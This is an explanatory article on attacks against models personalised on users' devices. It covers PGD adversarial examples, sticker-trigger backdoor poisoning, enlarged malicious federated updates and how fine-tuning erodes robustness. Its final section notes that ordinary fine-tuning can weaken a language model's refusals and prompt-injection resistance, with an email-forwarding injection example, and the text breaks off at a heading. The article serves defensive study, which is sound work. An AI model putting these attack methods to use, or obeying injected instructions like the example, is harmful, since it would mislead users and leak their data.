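# Adversarial and poisoning attacks on models personalised on a user's device

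## How a model is personalised on a device and how it can be attacked

On-device personalisation means training a machine-learning model further on a user's phone, tablet or laptop, with that user's own data. A developer first trains one model, called the shared model, on a large general dataset and ships the same copy to every device. Each device can then adjust its copy to its owner, producing a personal model. Developers do this mostly to protect privacy, since the user's photos and messages can stay on the device, and to make the model better at handling what that user photographs or types.

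A photo app might use a shared model to sort pictures into albums. The model recognises cats in general but keeps filing the phone owner's hairless cat under "other". The owner corrects it a few dozen times, the phone trains on the corrections overnight, and the mistakes stop. An attacker can craft a picture that the finished model gets wrong, or can tamper with what the model learns. The damage can spread to the shared model, and through it to other people's phones, only if the owner's phone sends information back to the developer's server.

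### From shared model to personal model

Training needs examples labelled with correct answers, and ordinary phone use produces them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, point out that typed text already contains its labels, since each word is the correct prediction from the words before it. For photos, they suggest using what the owner deletes, shares or views. In the sorting app, each correction provides an example, with the picture as the input and the album the owner chose as the label.

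The training is ordinary gradient descent. The phone splits its stored examples into small batches. For each batch $b$ it computes the loss $\ell(w; b)$, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are when its weights are $w$, and then it shifts the weights a little:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell$ measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, so stepping against it lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A few passes over the data turn the shared model into a personal one. This is fine-tuning, because it starts from a trained model and uses a smaller dataset.

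The developer decides which weights can change during personalisation. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, which takes a lot of memory. One option that uses less is to freeze most of the network and train only the last layer. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn pixels into general features such as edges and textures, and the last layer uses those features to choose an album, so retraining it alone can often be enough.

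Another cheap option is an adapter, a small set of added weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze an original weight matrix $W_0$ and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}, \; r \ll \min(d, k)$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input and $h$ is its output. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank $r$ of 4 means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the shared one until training begins.

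Training only adapter weights reduces quality little, at least on language tasks. Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million adapter weights for RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights. The adapted model averaged 87.2 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning. For GPT-3, using adapters reduced the file to be stored from 350 GB to 35 MB. They ran these experiments on datacentre hardware, not on phones.

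Subtracting $BA$ from the merged LoRA weights gives back $W_0$. A model personalised with LoRA is therefore the shared model, which everyone with the app has, plus a small private difference, and this matters for security.

Many assistants described as personalised never change the model's weights. They write and store notes, such as "the user is vegetarian", and add them to the model's input in later conversations. At Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, someone asked how to train a coding agent on their own code style. The engineers answered that agents learn mainly through search and documentation, and advised writing the project's conventions into a file that the agent can look up. A malicious note can mislead such an assistant, but deleting the note removes it from every later input. If a model has already been trained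 on a bad example, deleting the example leaves the weights unchanged.

### What flows back to the server

In the simplest design, the server sends a model to the device and receives nothing back, so the personalised model never leaves the device. Apple presented its Core ML 3 framework to app developers in 2019 as a way to personalise a general model with the user's data while keeping that data private.

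Federated learning adds a return path. In the typical round that Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe, the server selects some phones that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered Wi-Fi. These phones download the current shared weights $w_t$ and a training program. Each one trains on its own data and sends back an update, meaning the change in the weights. The server combines the updates, changes the shared model and starts the next round. In the federated averaging method of McMahan and colleagues, the combination is a weighted mean:

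$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n} \, w^k_{t+1}$$

The sum runs over the phones in the round. $w^k_{t+1}$ stands for the weights that phone $k$ ends up with, $n_k$ for its number of training examples and $n$ for the total across those phones. With $\Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ as the update, the same rule reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n} \, \Delta_k$$

which makes one phone's influence easy to see. A phone with 100 of the round's 50,000 examples moves the shared model by 0.2% of its own update. An honest phone therefore hardly matters, and a dishonest one has to get around its small share, most simply by enlarging the update before sending it. The server can't recompute $\Delta_k$ to check it, because the data never left the phone.

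For real deployments, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 devices in a round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. They expect a given phone to take part in a training task only once. An attacker with one phone would then have only one chance to attack, unlike in simulations that let the attacker join every round.

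Avent and colleagues stress that the copies phones train during a federated round are temporary and never make the predictions the user sees, so these copies are not personal models either. The user gets the finished shared model only after the developer has tested it and rolled it out. A product can improve the shared model through federated learning and then fine-tune it locally for each owner.

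### What current products do

Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* describes two settings for its Gboard keyboard. "Personalize for you" improves voice and typing recognition for one user and saves the data on the phone, while "Improve for everyone" serves all users. Federated learning is on by default. It runs only while the phone is charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use, and it sends Google what the phone has learned but not the text itself. Google doesn't specify whether "Personalize for you" retrains a model's weights or just keeps a list of learned words, so it's not clear whether Gboard also builds a personal model.

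*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every Gboard language model in production that Google trains on user data uses federated learning with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that the trained model reveals little about any one person. These small models handle features like next-word prediction. Gboard's proofreading feature uses a large language model, which Google fine-tunes on synthetic text because training it on phones would strain current federated systems. Users' typing can still have a limited, indirect influence on this model, because Google uses small models trained by federated learning to help identify synthetic examples that resemble real typing, and gives those examples more weight. Gboard also finds words that are gaining popularity through a process separate from model training, which Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential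 federated analytics* describes.

Apple lets app developers train models on the user's device. An app can update a Core ML model there at runtime, for example to recommend the drink that someone orders every day, according to *Model Personalization* in Apple's 2026 developer documentation. Apple's *MLUpdateTask* dates the feature to iOS 13, and coremltools' *Updatable Models Overview* lists neural networks among the updatable models.

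Apple has since changed the tools it recommends. At the 2026 question session, it recommended its Core AI framework for new neural-network work and MLX, a lower-level library, for on-device training. It described Core ML as now focused on traditional methods such as decision trees. An Apple engineer confirmed in the forum thread *Core ML RIP?* that the company still supports Core ML. All of this documents what apps can do, but not how many of them train models.

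Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (February 2026) mentions personalised speech recognition models that may draw on information stored on the device. A small sample of the user's requests also syncs between their devices, with end-to-end encryption, to improve recognition on each one. A bad sample could presumably spread the same way, but only to that user's other devices. The statement doesn't mention sending model updates to Apple, but it does say that Apple stores transcripts of requests and may use them to fine-tune Siri and its speech recognition.

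Other Apple features have narrower channels. Apple promises not to train its foundation models on private personal data or interactions unless the user opts in. It also uses differential privacy to learn overall trends from users who opt in to Device Analytics. In 2019, Avent and colleagues listed Apple as a user of federated learning in iOS 13, for the QuickType keyboard and the "Hey Siri" voice classifier, but those products have changed since. Going by the 2026 statement, an attacker with a phone would have to influence Siri's central models through the requests they make, not through forged weight updates.

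### Fooling a finished model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes "slightly" precise by defining a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. For images, each pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and $\varepsilon$ is 8, a person will barely notice the difference.

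Within that limit the attacker looks for the change that raises the model's loss the most. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from the original picture $x$ or a random point near it and repeats one step:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left( x^{(i)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, y) \right) \right)$$

This works like training, except that the attacker keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss $L$ for the true label $y$. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only its sign, and shifts the pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then limits each pixel's total change to at most $\varepsilon$. After some repetitions, a photo of a receipt still looks like a receipt to a person, but the app classifies it as a cat.

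Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and they conjecture from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. Other kinds of attack might, so a robust accuracy measured with PGD (the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack) is best read as an upper bound.

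### Corrupting what the model learns

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's weights. Model poisoning suits federated learning particularly well because an attacker who controls a phone can send any update they choose, without having to doctor any photos.

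Attackers can use poisoning to make a model worse overall, change its answers on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor. For example, an attacker might get thirty pictures with a small yellow sticker in the corner into the owner's "receipts" album before the phone trains its personal model. The model may learn that the sticker means "receipt" and put any picture with the sticker in that album, while sorting everything else normally so that the owner has no reason to suspect anything. The sticker is the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of stickered pictures that the model puts in the album the attacker chose.

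NIST notes that a backdoor poisoning attacker has to both plant the examples and later present the trigger. An attacker who can only send the owner pictures also can't choose the albums that serve as their labels. That attacker has to rely on what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, in which the examples work with labels that someone else assigned.

### Who the attacker is and what they know

For the photo app, four kinds of attacker are plausible.

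| Attacker | What they control | What they can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger who sends a picture | One input to the finished model | The personal model's answer on that picture |
| Someone who feeds the owner's data, say through a shared album | Some training examples, seldom their labels | The personal model, and the shared model if updates go back |
| A malicious app on the phone | Stored photos if it has permission; the model itself if it breaks the phone's isolation between apps | The same, with more control |
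| The phone's owner | Data, weights and anything the phone sends | The shared model if updates go back; other people's phones through inputs crafted on the owner's copy |

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on mobile AI, judge how realistic different kinds of attacker access are. They consider control over inputs a strong assumption, because users normally decide what their own models see. That reasoning fits a camera app better than a photo library that fills up with pictures from group chats. Huang and colleagues find attacks on the model file more practical, since the file ships to every device and an attacker can take it apart on their own phone. An attacker can also easily watch a model run on their own phone, but doing so on someone else's is much harder. The review also states that research on the security of mobile models has dealt solely with models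 that don't change after installation, and that on-device training remains unexplored. The evidence on personal models therefore comes mostly from related settings, such as image classifiers and simulated devices.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the target model. A white-box attacker knows all of its weights, while a black-box attacker knows none of them but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. This knowledge can make a large difference to how well an attack works. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, on perturbed inputs (adversarial training). It kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and more than 64% against attackers without direct access to it.

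Personalisation can turn a white-box attack into a grey-box one. Anyone can install the photo app and try to extract the shared model, although Huang and colleagues caution that custom encryption can make this hard. An attacker who succeeds has white-box knowledge of the model on every phone that still runs it unchanged. Once a phone has trained its copy, the attacker knows the original weights but not how training changed them, so the attack is grey-box. If the phone trained only the last layer, the attacker still knows every other layer exactly.

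## What further training does to resistance against adversarial inputs

Keeping the personal weights secret protects a phone only until an attacker obtains them. After that, the personal model's resistance to adversarial inputs depends mostly on the shared model it came from. An ordinary shared model has almost no resistance even before fine-tuning. If the developer made the shared model robust through adversarial training, one run of ordinary fine-tuning can still remove nearly all of that resistance.

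### Robust and non-robust features

A feature is any pattern in the input that helps a model predict the label. A robust feature still predicts the right label after any change within the attacker's limit. The outline of a cat is a plausible example, since shifting every pixel by 8 steps out of 255 leaves the outline in place. A non-robust feature also predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but a tiny change can make it predict the wrong one. It might be a faint texture pattern that no person would notice.

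Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, trace this idea to two earlier groups. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a conflict between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable for some kinds of data. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that are useful on clean images but sensitive to small perturbations.

Ordinary training doesn't favour robust features, because any feature that helps on the training pictures lowers the loss, and none of those pictures contains an attack. A narrow dataset makes this worse when its classes look alike. Suppose a phone's owner wants to sort receipts from invoices. Both are white rectangles covered in print, so the robust features that distinguish paper from cats don't help, and the model has to rely on finer cues. A small collection also contains coincidences that the model can use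 as shortcuts, such as the same kitchen table under every receipt.

### A toy model of fragile accuracy

At the 2025 computer-vision conference ICCV, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, presented a small mathematical model of this effect. Each input has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It has one robust feature, $x_1$, that matches the label closely, and $d$ weak ones:

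$$x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by a small amount $\eta$ towards the correct label. With $\eta = 0.02$, a single feature predicts the label correctly 50.8% of the time, and the average of 10,000 such features does so about 97.7% of the time.

The classifier adds up the weighted features and answers with the sign of the total. Its pre-trained weights put $1/d$ on every weak feature and nothing on the robust one, and fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ in $k$ places. Li and colleagues treat the total, multiplied by the true label, as a normal variable with mean $\frac{k+d}{d}\eta$ and variance $\frac{k+d}{d^2}$. The answer is correct when this variable is positive. For 99% accuracy the mean has to lie at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero, which gives

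$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

With $d = 10{,}000$ weak features and $k = 100$ updated weights, $\eta$ must be at least 0.0232 for the model to reach 99% accuracy. If fine-tuning updates every weight ($k = d$), the minimum drops to 0.0165. Li and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy with weaker features, which makes the model more vulnerable. An attacker can cut accuracy from 99% to 1% by shifting every weak feature by $2\eta$ against the label. At these minimums, the shift is 0.046 with 100 updated weights and 0.033 with full fine-tuning, both far smaller than the natural noise of 1.

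The drop from 0.0232 to 0.0165 rests on a doubtful step, though. The variance formula counts the $k$ updated weights as $k$ fresh, independent features, whereas the classifier as defined puts extra weight on features it already uses. Doubling a feature's weight quadruples its share of the variance. The total variance is then $(d+3k)/d^2$, and the condition becomes

$$\eta \ge 2.33 \, \frac{\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}$$

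For $k = 100$ this gives 0.0234. For $k = d$ it gives 0.0233, exactly the value without fine-tuning, because doubling all the weights of a linear classifier never changes the sign of its output.

The toy model explains how thousands of weak features can add up to an accurate but fragile classifier, but it gives no good reason to think that training more weights makes the classifier more fragile. It also leaves out learning, since Li and colleagues set the weights by hand and give the robust feature no weight. And $\eta$ describes the data, so we can't use a bound on $\eta$ to predict which features a real network will learn.

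### What happens during ordinary fine-tuning

Li and colleagues ran more informative experiments. They started from ViT-Base, an image model with ordinary pre-training on 14 million images, and fine-tuned it with seven methods. This produced 231 models across six datasets, five of which they used for the adversarial tests. They attacked the models using white-box PGD with 15 steps and a limit of 1/255 per pixel, much tighter than the 8/255 allowed in many other experiments. They repeated the attack throughout each model's fine-tuning, every 50 training steps at the start, to see when resistance appeared and disappeared.

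On Caltech-256, a set of photos of 256 kinds of object, accuracy on unperturbed pictures reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on attacked pictures, or robust accuracy, rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell steadily to about 10% at convergence. By then, the attack made the model misclassify about eight in nine of the pictures it classified correctly when they were unperturbed.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to use its pre-trained features for the new task, and later picks up fragile features to gain the last bit of accuracy. The early rise in robust accuracy has a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning begins with some random weights, including a new last layer, so the model gets most pictures wrong at first, with or without an attack. Robust accuracy then has to rise if the model learns anything robust. The later fall is better evidence for their account,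 because it happened while ordinary accuracy was high.

How far robustness fell depended on the task. It declined gently on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in the pre-training data, but dropped sharply on Caltech-256, CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) as accuracy gained its last ten percentage points. This fits the idea that telling similar things apart requires fragile cues.

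To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against robust accuracy for the model at each test point. They kept the points that no other point beat on both measures and computed the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means a better compromise between the two.

| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
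| BitFit | Only the constants (biases) added in each layer | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Adapter modules | Small extra layers | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | Low-rank additions to the weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Compacter | A compressed form of adapter modules | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | Scaling factors on internal signals | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
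| Linear probing | The last layer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

BitFit scores 81.5% above the seven-method average on CIFAR-10 and 75% above it on CIFAR-100. Compacter leads on the other three datasets, scoring 24% above the average on Caltech-256, 34.6% on CUB-200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs. (The paper's abstract gives the 57.5% figure for Caltech-256, which doesn't match the table.) Li and colleagues conclude that bias-only training suits simple tasks, and that harder tasks require changes in or around the attention layers, which relate different areas of the picture.

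The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. Compacter beats BitFit by only 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets, and the table gives no error ranges. LoRA and adapter modules also work in or around the attention layers, yet both do worse than full fine-tuning on Caltech-256. Training fewer weights doesn't reliably help either, since last-layer training has the lowest score on three of the five datasets. The area is also based on each method's best results during training, while a phone's owner normally gets the final model.

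All of this concerns starting models without adversarial training, which have little robustness even before further training. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports results for CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, before any fine-tuning. CLIP classified 81.72% of unperturbed Caltech-256 pictures correctly, but only 0.13% under PGD with a limit of 4/255. On Food101, a set of food photos, its accuracy fell from 83.86% to zero. An attack on a model like this can succeed even if personalisation hasn't weakened the model.

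A phone also has much less data to train on. The main datasets held 10,000 to 60,000 pictures, while the photo app's owner corrects a few dozen. With 48 photos in batches of 16, the phone takes three steps per pass, so it would reach step 400 only after 133 passes. Training might stop long before the decline that Li and colleagues saw, or the model might memorise 48 photos much sooner than a network memorises Caltech-256, and their curves don't show which would happen.

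A developer who tests a personal model only on unusual pictures could also miss that it has lost most of its resistance to attackers. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on such pictures, for example sketches and paintings when the training set had been photos. Accuracy on these pictures closely followed ordinary accuracy and levelled off, without the steep fall seen in resistance to attack.

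### Losing the robustness of a shared model

A developer can make the shared model robust before shipping it, and the personalised model might inherit that robustness, just as it may inherit fragility. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that models given ordinary pre-training on ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, were more accurate on the new task than models without it, but also more sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

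Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, tested this with image models that already had adversarial training on ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255. They fine-tuned some copies on ordinary pictures and others on perturbed ones. They then attacked them all with ten steps of PGD and a limit of 8/255. These are their results for Swin, a transformer for images, on Caltech-256, in per cent:

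| Trained weights | Ordinary fine-tuning: accuracy | Ordinary fine-tuning: robust accuracy | Adversarial fine-tuning: accuracy | Adversarial fine-tuning: robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 87.89 | 0.16 | 77.35 | 49.13 |
| Biases | 88.49 | 0.79 | 79.50 | 52.43 |
| LoRA | 87.24 | 1.49 | 77.02 | 50.25 |
| Last layer | 85.01 | 47.10 | 81.79 | 54.47 |

Ordinary full fine-tuning removed almost all the robustness. LoRA did little better, although it leaves the original weights in place and only adds to them. Even a small addition in every layer can change what the network computes. Bias-only training, which did very well in the comparison by Li and colleagues, kept less than 1%.

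Training only the last layer kept 47.10%, though ordinary accuracy was about three points lower than with full fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues explain that this method leaves the robust features in the layers below unchanged. This also explains why last-layer training did poorly in the earlier experiments, where the features were fragile from the start, so preserving them didn't help.

The pattern is less clear in other tests. On CIFAR-10, ordinary last-layer training of Swin kept 21.91% robust accuracy, compared with 0.92% for full fine-tuning, but ordinary accuracy was only 90.33%, compared with 98.66%. The frozen features suited those small images less well. With ViT on Caltech-256, robust accuracy was 32.72% after last-layer training and 6.41% after full fine-tuning. Across 51 models and five datasets, adversarial last-layer training did best relative to full fine-tuning when the frozen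 features already gave good ordinary accuracy (correlation 0.896).

For the photo app, retraining only the last layer is therefore a good option if the owner's new albums resemble the images the shared model was trained on. If the owner photographs something very different, such as X-ray images, the developer has a harder choice between accuracy and inherited robustness.

Other researchers have tried to keep the inherited robustness while changing more of the network. *BIRD* (2025) reports that Shafahi and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning for changes to the features that feed the last layer. Such methods assume that robust features carry over to the new kind of picture. According to *BIRD*, this holds only if the pre-training data are large and diverse. Language models can similarly lose trained-in behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

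A model can also adapt by using examples in its input, without changing its weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, this can preserve robustness. A sufficiently deep transformer with adversarial pre-training can approach the best possible robust accuracy on a new task after seeing only clean examples. One with ordinary pre-training can't, however many examples it gets. The proof covers linear transformers and data drawn from Gaussian clusters, which is very different from photos on a phone, but it is consistent with the measurements in one respect, that the model has to be robust before personalisation starts.

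### Adversarial fine-tuning

The standard remedy is to attack the model during fine-tuning and train it on the results. For $n$ training photos $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the objective that Hua and colleagues use comes to

$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell(w, w_0; \, x_i + \delta_i, \, y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation $\delta_i$ of each photo within the per-pixel limit $\varepsilon$. The outer minimum is the phone's training, which adjusts the trainable weights $w$ to reduce that worst-case loss and leaves the frozen weights $w_0$ unchanged. In practice the phone would run a few steps of PGD on each photo, then take an ordinary training step on the perturbed photo with its correct label. A feature that the perturbation can reverse no longer lowers the loss, so training tends to reduce the model's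 reliance on it.

As the table above shows, this raised the robust accuracy of Swin after full fine-tuning on Caltech-256 from 0.16% to 49.13%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 87.89% to 77.35%. For the owner, that would mean roughly ten more misfiled photos in every hundred, even if no attack ever came.

Hua and colleagues improved full adversarial fine-tuning by adversarially training the last layer before updating the other weights, so that a randomly initialised last layer wouldn't disturb the robust features. Averaged over five datasets, this raised ordinary accuracy from 76.28% to 84.01% and robust accuracy from 40.04% to 46.25%.

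Adversarial fine-tuning works far less well when it starts from an ordinary shared model. A Swin model with ordinary pre-training reached 0.29% accuracy on Caltech-256 after adversarial fine-tuning with LoRA, so it had learned nothing. The same procedure gave 77.02% when it started from an adversarially trained Swin. This matters because nearly all widely used models in public repositories are non-robust, as Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*.

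Ngnawé and colleagues looked at why this happens and found that ordinary models take a long time to start learning a new task when they are trained on perturbed pictures from the first step. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, one model began to make progress around epoch 10 on Caltech, around epoch 25 on a set of car pictures and only after epoch 30 on aircraft. (An epoch is one pass over the training data.) Their solution starts with unperturbed pictures and gradually raises the perturbation limit. On the aircraft set, this raised a ViT model's ordinary accuracy from 6.4% to 58.6% and its robust accuracy from 2.8% to 13.2%. But on the dog breeds, it raised the same model's ordinary accuracy from 56.40% to 70.69% while lowering its robust accuracy at the full limit from 19.97% to 15.69%.

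Small datasets show the same problem. *DAC-LoRA* (Umrajkar, 2025) adapted ordinary CLIP models with LoRA. The baseline, trained on four clean examples per class, reached 80.99% accuracy on Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, but only 10.08% under PGD. Straightforward adversarial fine-tuning left the model with 4.80% accuracy on clean pictures. When training began with weak attacks and gradually strengthened them, the model reached 81.98% on clean pictures and 44.45% under attack. This is encouraging for phones, but the benchmark had equal numbers of pictures per class, and an owner's corrections might include many examples of one class and very few of another.

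More training examples still help. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) adapts a model through adversarial prompt tuning. The model's combined score for accuracy and robustness over 11 datasets rose from 19.96% with one example per class to 24.78% with four and 30.11% with sixteen. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared many ways to fine-tune for robustness with little data and found that robust pre-training clearly worked best when resources were limited.

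None of these few-example results measures how much robustness an adversarially trained shared model would lose if it were trained further on a few dozen ordinary photos. Hua and colleagues trained for 40 passes over 14,649 Caltech images, 57 per class. A shorter run on fewer photos moves the weights less, so it may well reduce robustness less, but that is a guess.

### The cost on a phone

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass for each batch. In adversarial training with seven-step PGD, the phone makes seven more of each to craft the perturbations.

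*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) compares ordinary and adversarial training times for a Swin model on Caltech-256, using an A100, a datacentre graphics chip. Adversarial training made full fine-tuning take about six times as long, up from 2.26 hours to 13.50, and last-layer training almost 17 times as long, up from 0.71 hours to 11.98. The increase is larger for last-layer training because its backward pass can ordinarily stop at the last layer, whereas crafting an attack changes pixels and so requires a backward pass through the entire network. Freezing most of the weights therefore saves little time in adversarial training.

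If the same ratios held on a phone, a 20-minute last-layer run would take more than five and a half hours, most of a night on the charger. The fast gradient sign method reduces the time by replacing the small PGD steps with a single large one. Zhao and Bagchi found that it cut the time to about a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by an average of only 0.39 points at a limit of 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. When a model is trained from scratch with this method, it often resists the one-step attack but loses all its robustness to PGD. They saw no such collapse at these limits, but they started from adversarially trained weights, so the same stability isn't guaranteed on a phone that starts from an ordinary shared model.

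Memory may be a bigger obstacle than time. An owner with 48 corrected photos has about 0.3% as many as Hua and colleagues trained on, so even a slow method has little to process. But the network has to fit in memory however few photos there are. *FedProphet* (2024) points out that phones may lack the memory to train a large model and would have to keep moving weights and intermediate results to and from storage. These transfers can take longer than the computation, and each extra adversarial pass adds more.

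Training fewer weights saves some of that memory. Wang and colleagues do a short adversarial trial run, then update only the roughly 5% of weights that had the largest gradients. On CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, a standard image transformer, their method scored 2.83 points higher than LoRA on robust accuracy while training 3.1 million weights instead of 4.7 million. The phone needs to keep gradients and optimiser data for only the selected weights, but it still computes the full gradient, so the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

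A developer can spare the phone most of this work by doing the adversarial training centrally and letting the phone retrain only the last layer in the ordinary way. In the Swin experiment on Caltech-256, that kept 47.10% robust accuracy, compared with 54.47% for adversarial last-layer training. The phone would get most of the protection without crafting any attacks. However, the developer has to do a compute-intensive pre-training run, and the shared model is usually less accurate.

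### Lorica: sharing the work between devices

*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) has many devices train a robust adapter together, because one device has too little data for adversarial training to work well, particularly for things its owner rarely photographs. An earlier version of the system was called Sylva. Ordinary federated learning would also let a model learn from all the devices' data, but it produces one model for everybody.

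In Lorica, each device crafts PGD attacks on its own pictures and trains a LoRA adapter and a last layer to resist them. It uploads the adapter and keeps the last layer on the device. To halve the number of adapter weights it trains, the device freezes the matrix $A$ and trains only $B$. The server combines the adapters, giving more weight to those that resemble others, and filters out extreme ones as possible attacks. It sends back a global adapter and another averaged over a group of similar devices.

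During this first phase, each device minimises a sum of three terms, in which the constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance:

$$L_{\text{attack}} + a \, L_{\text{match}} + b \, L_{\text{drift}}$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on perturbed pictures, with extra weight for classes that are rare on the device. $L_{\text{match}}$ grows when the model gives different outputs for a picture and its perturbed copy. $L_{\text{drift}}$ is the squared distance between the device's adapter and a blend of the two adapters from the server. Penalising this distance keeps the adapter from drifting too far when it trains on the device's small dataset.

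In Lorica's second phase, each device trains alone on unperturbed pictures to regain accuracy on them. Since ordinary fine-tuning can destroy robustness, Lorica retrains only a few layers and freezes the rest. A small gating network tries out different layers and selects those whose retraining improves accuracy the most for the least loss of robustness.

Qi and colleagues tested Lorica with 15 simulated devices. On CIFAR-10 with the ViT-B model, its personal models averaged 60.83% accuracy on unperturbed images and 57.52% under PGD, compared with 59.03% and 55.03% for Sylva. The simplest baseline, federated averaging with PGD training, reached 39.25% and 42.50%. The reported gains of "up to" 55.0% in accuracy and 35.3% in robustness are relative improvements over this weakest baseline, or about 22 and 15 percentage points. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images, Lorica's accuracy was 81.54%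 without an attack and 73.92% under PGD.

These figures are hard to trust fully because several baselines are more accurate under attack than without one. On CIFAR-100, the simplest baseline classifies 12.45% of unperturbed pictures correctly and 25.27% of attacked ones. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so a worst-case attack can't raise accuracy. Either the attack was much weaker than the worst case or the two numbers come from different conditions, and in both cases the robust accuracies may be too high.

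Robustness also depends on the number of attack steps used in training. Lorica reached 50.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with three PGD steps and 57.52% with ten, the default, while ordinary accuracy dropped by less than a point. Fifteen steps added 1.6 points of robustness but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 3.5 points. The default setting therefore needs ten crafting passes for every update, more than the seven in the timings by Zhao and Bagchi.

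Qi and colleagues also timed Lorica on real hardware, including the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for self-driving cars, but not on a phone. With Lorica, training ViT-B on the Jetson took about 800 seconds per epoch and 2.73 GB of memory, compared with 1,130 seconds and 4.86 GB for ordinary federated adversarial training. The first phase has 50 rounds of five epochs each, which would take about 56 hours at that speed. A phone that trains only at night while charging would need a week or more, and it would have to send the server a new adapter after every round.

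## How fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens a language model's safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malware. They may also train a model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a line in an email telling the owner's assistant to forward the rest of the inbox. Because both kinds of resistance come from training, further training can weaken them. Image classifiers lose robustness by relying on fragile features, whereas a language model can start answering harmful requests after training only on ordinary questions and helpful answers.

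Phones can already do this kind of training. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a server first trains the model for a general task, and the phone then trains an adapter on its owner's history, using each past record as one example. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) presents a framework for fine-tuning language models on phones with private data. An assistant that drafts replies could train overnight on a few hundred messages its owner has sent. None of these messages would have to be harmful or planted by an attacker.

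### The first demonstration

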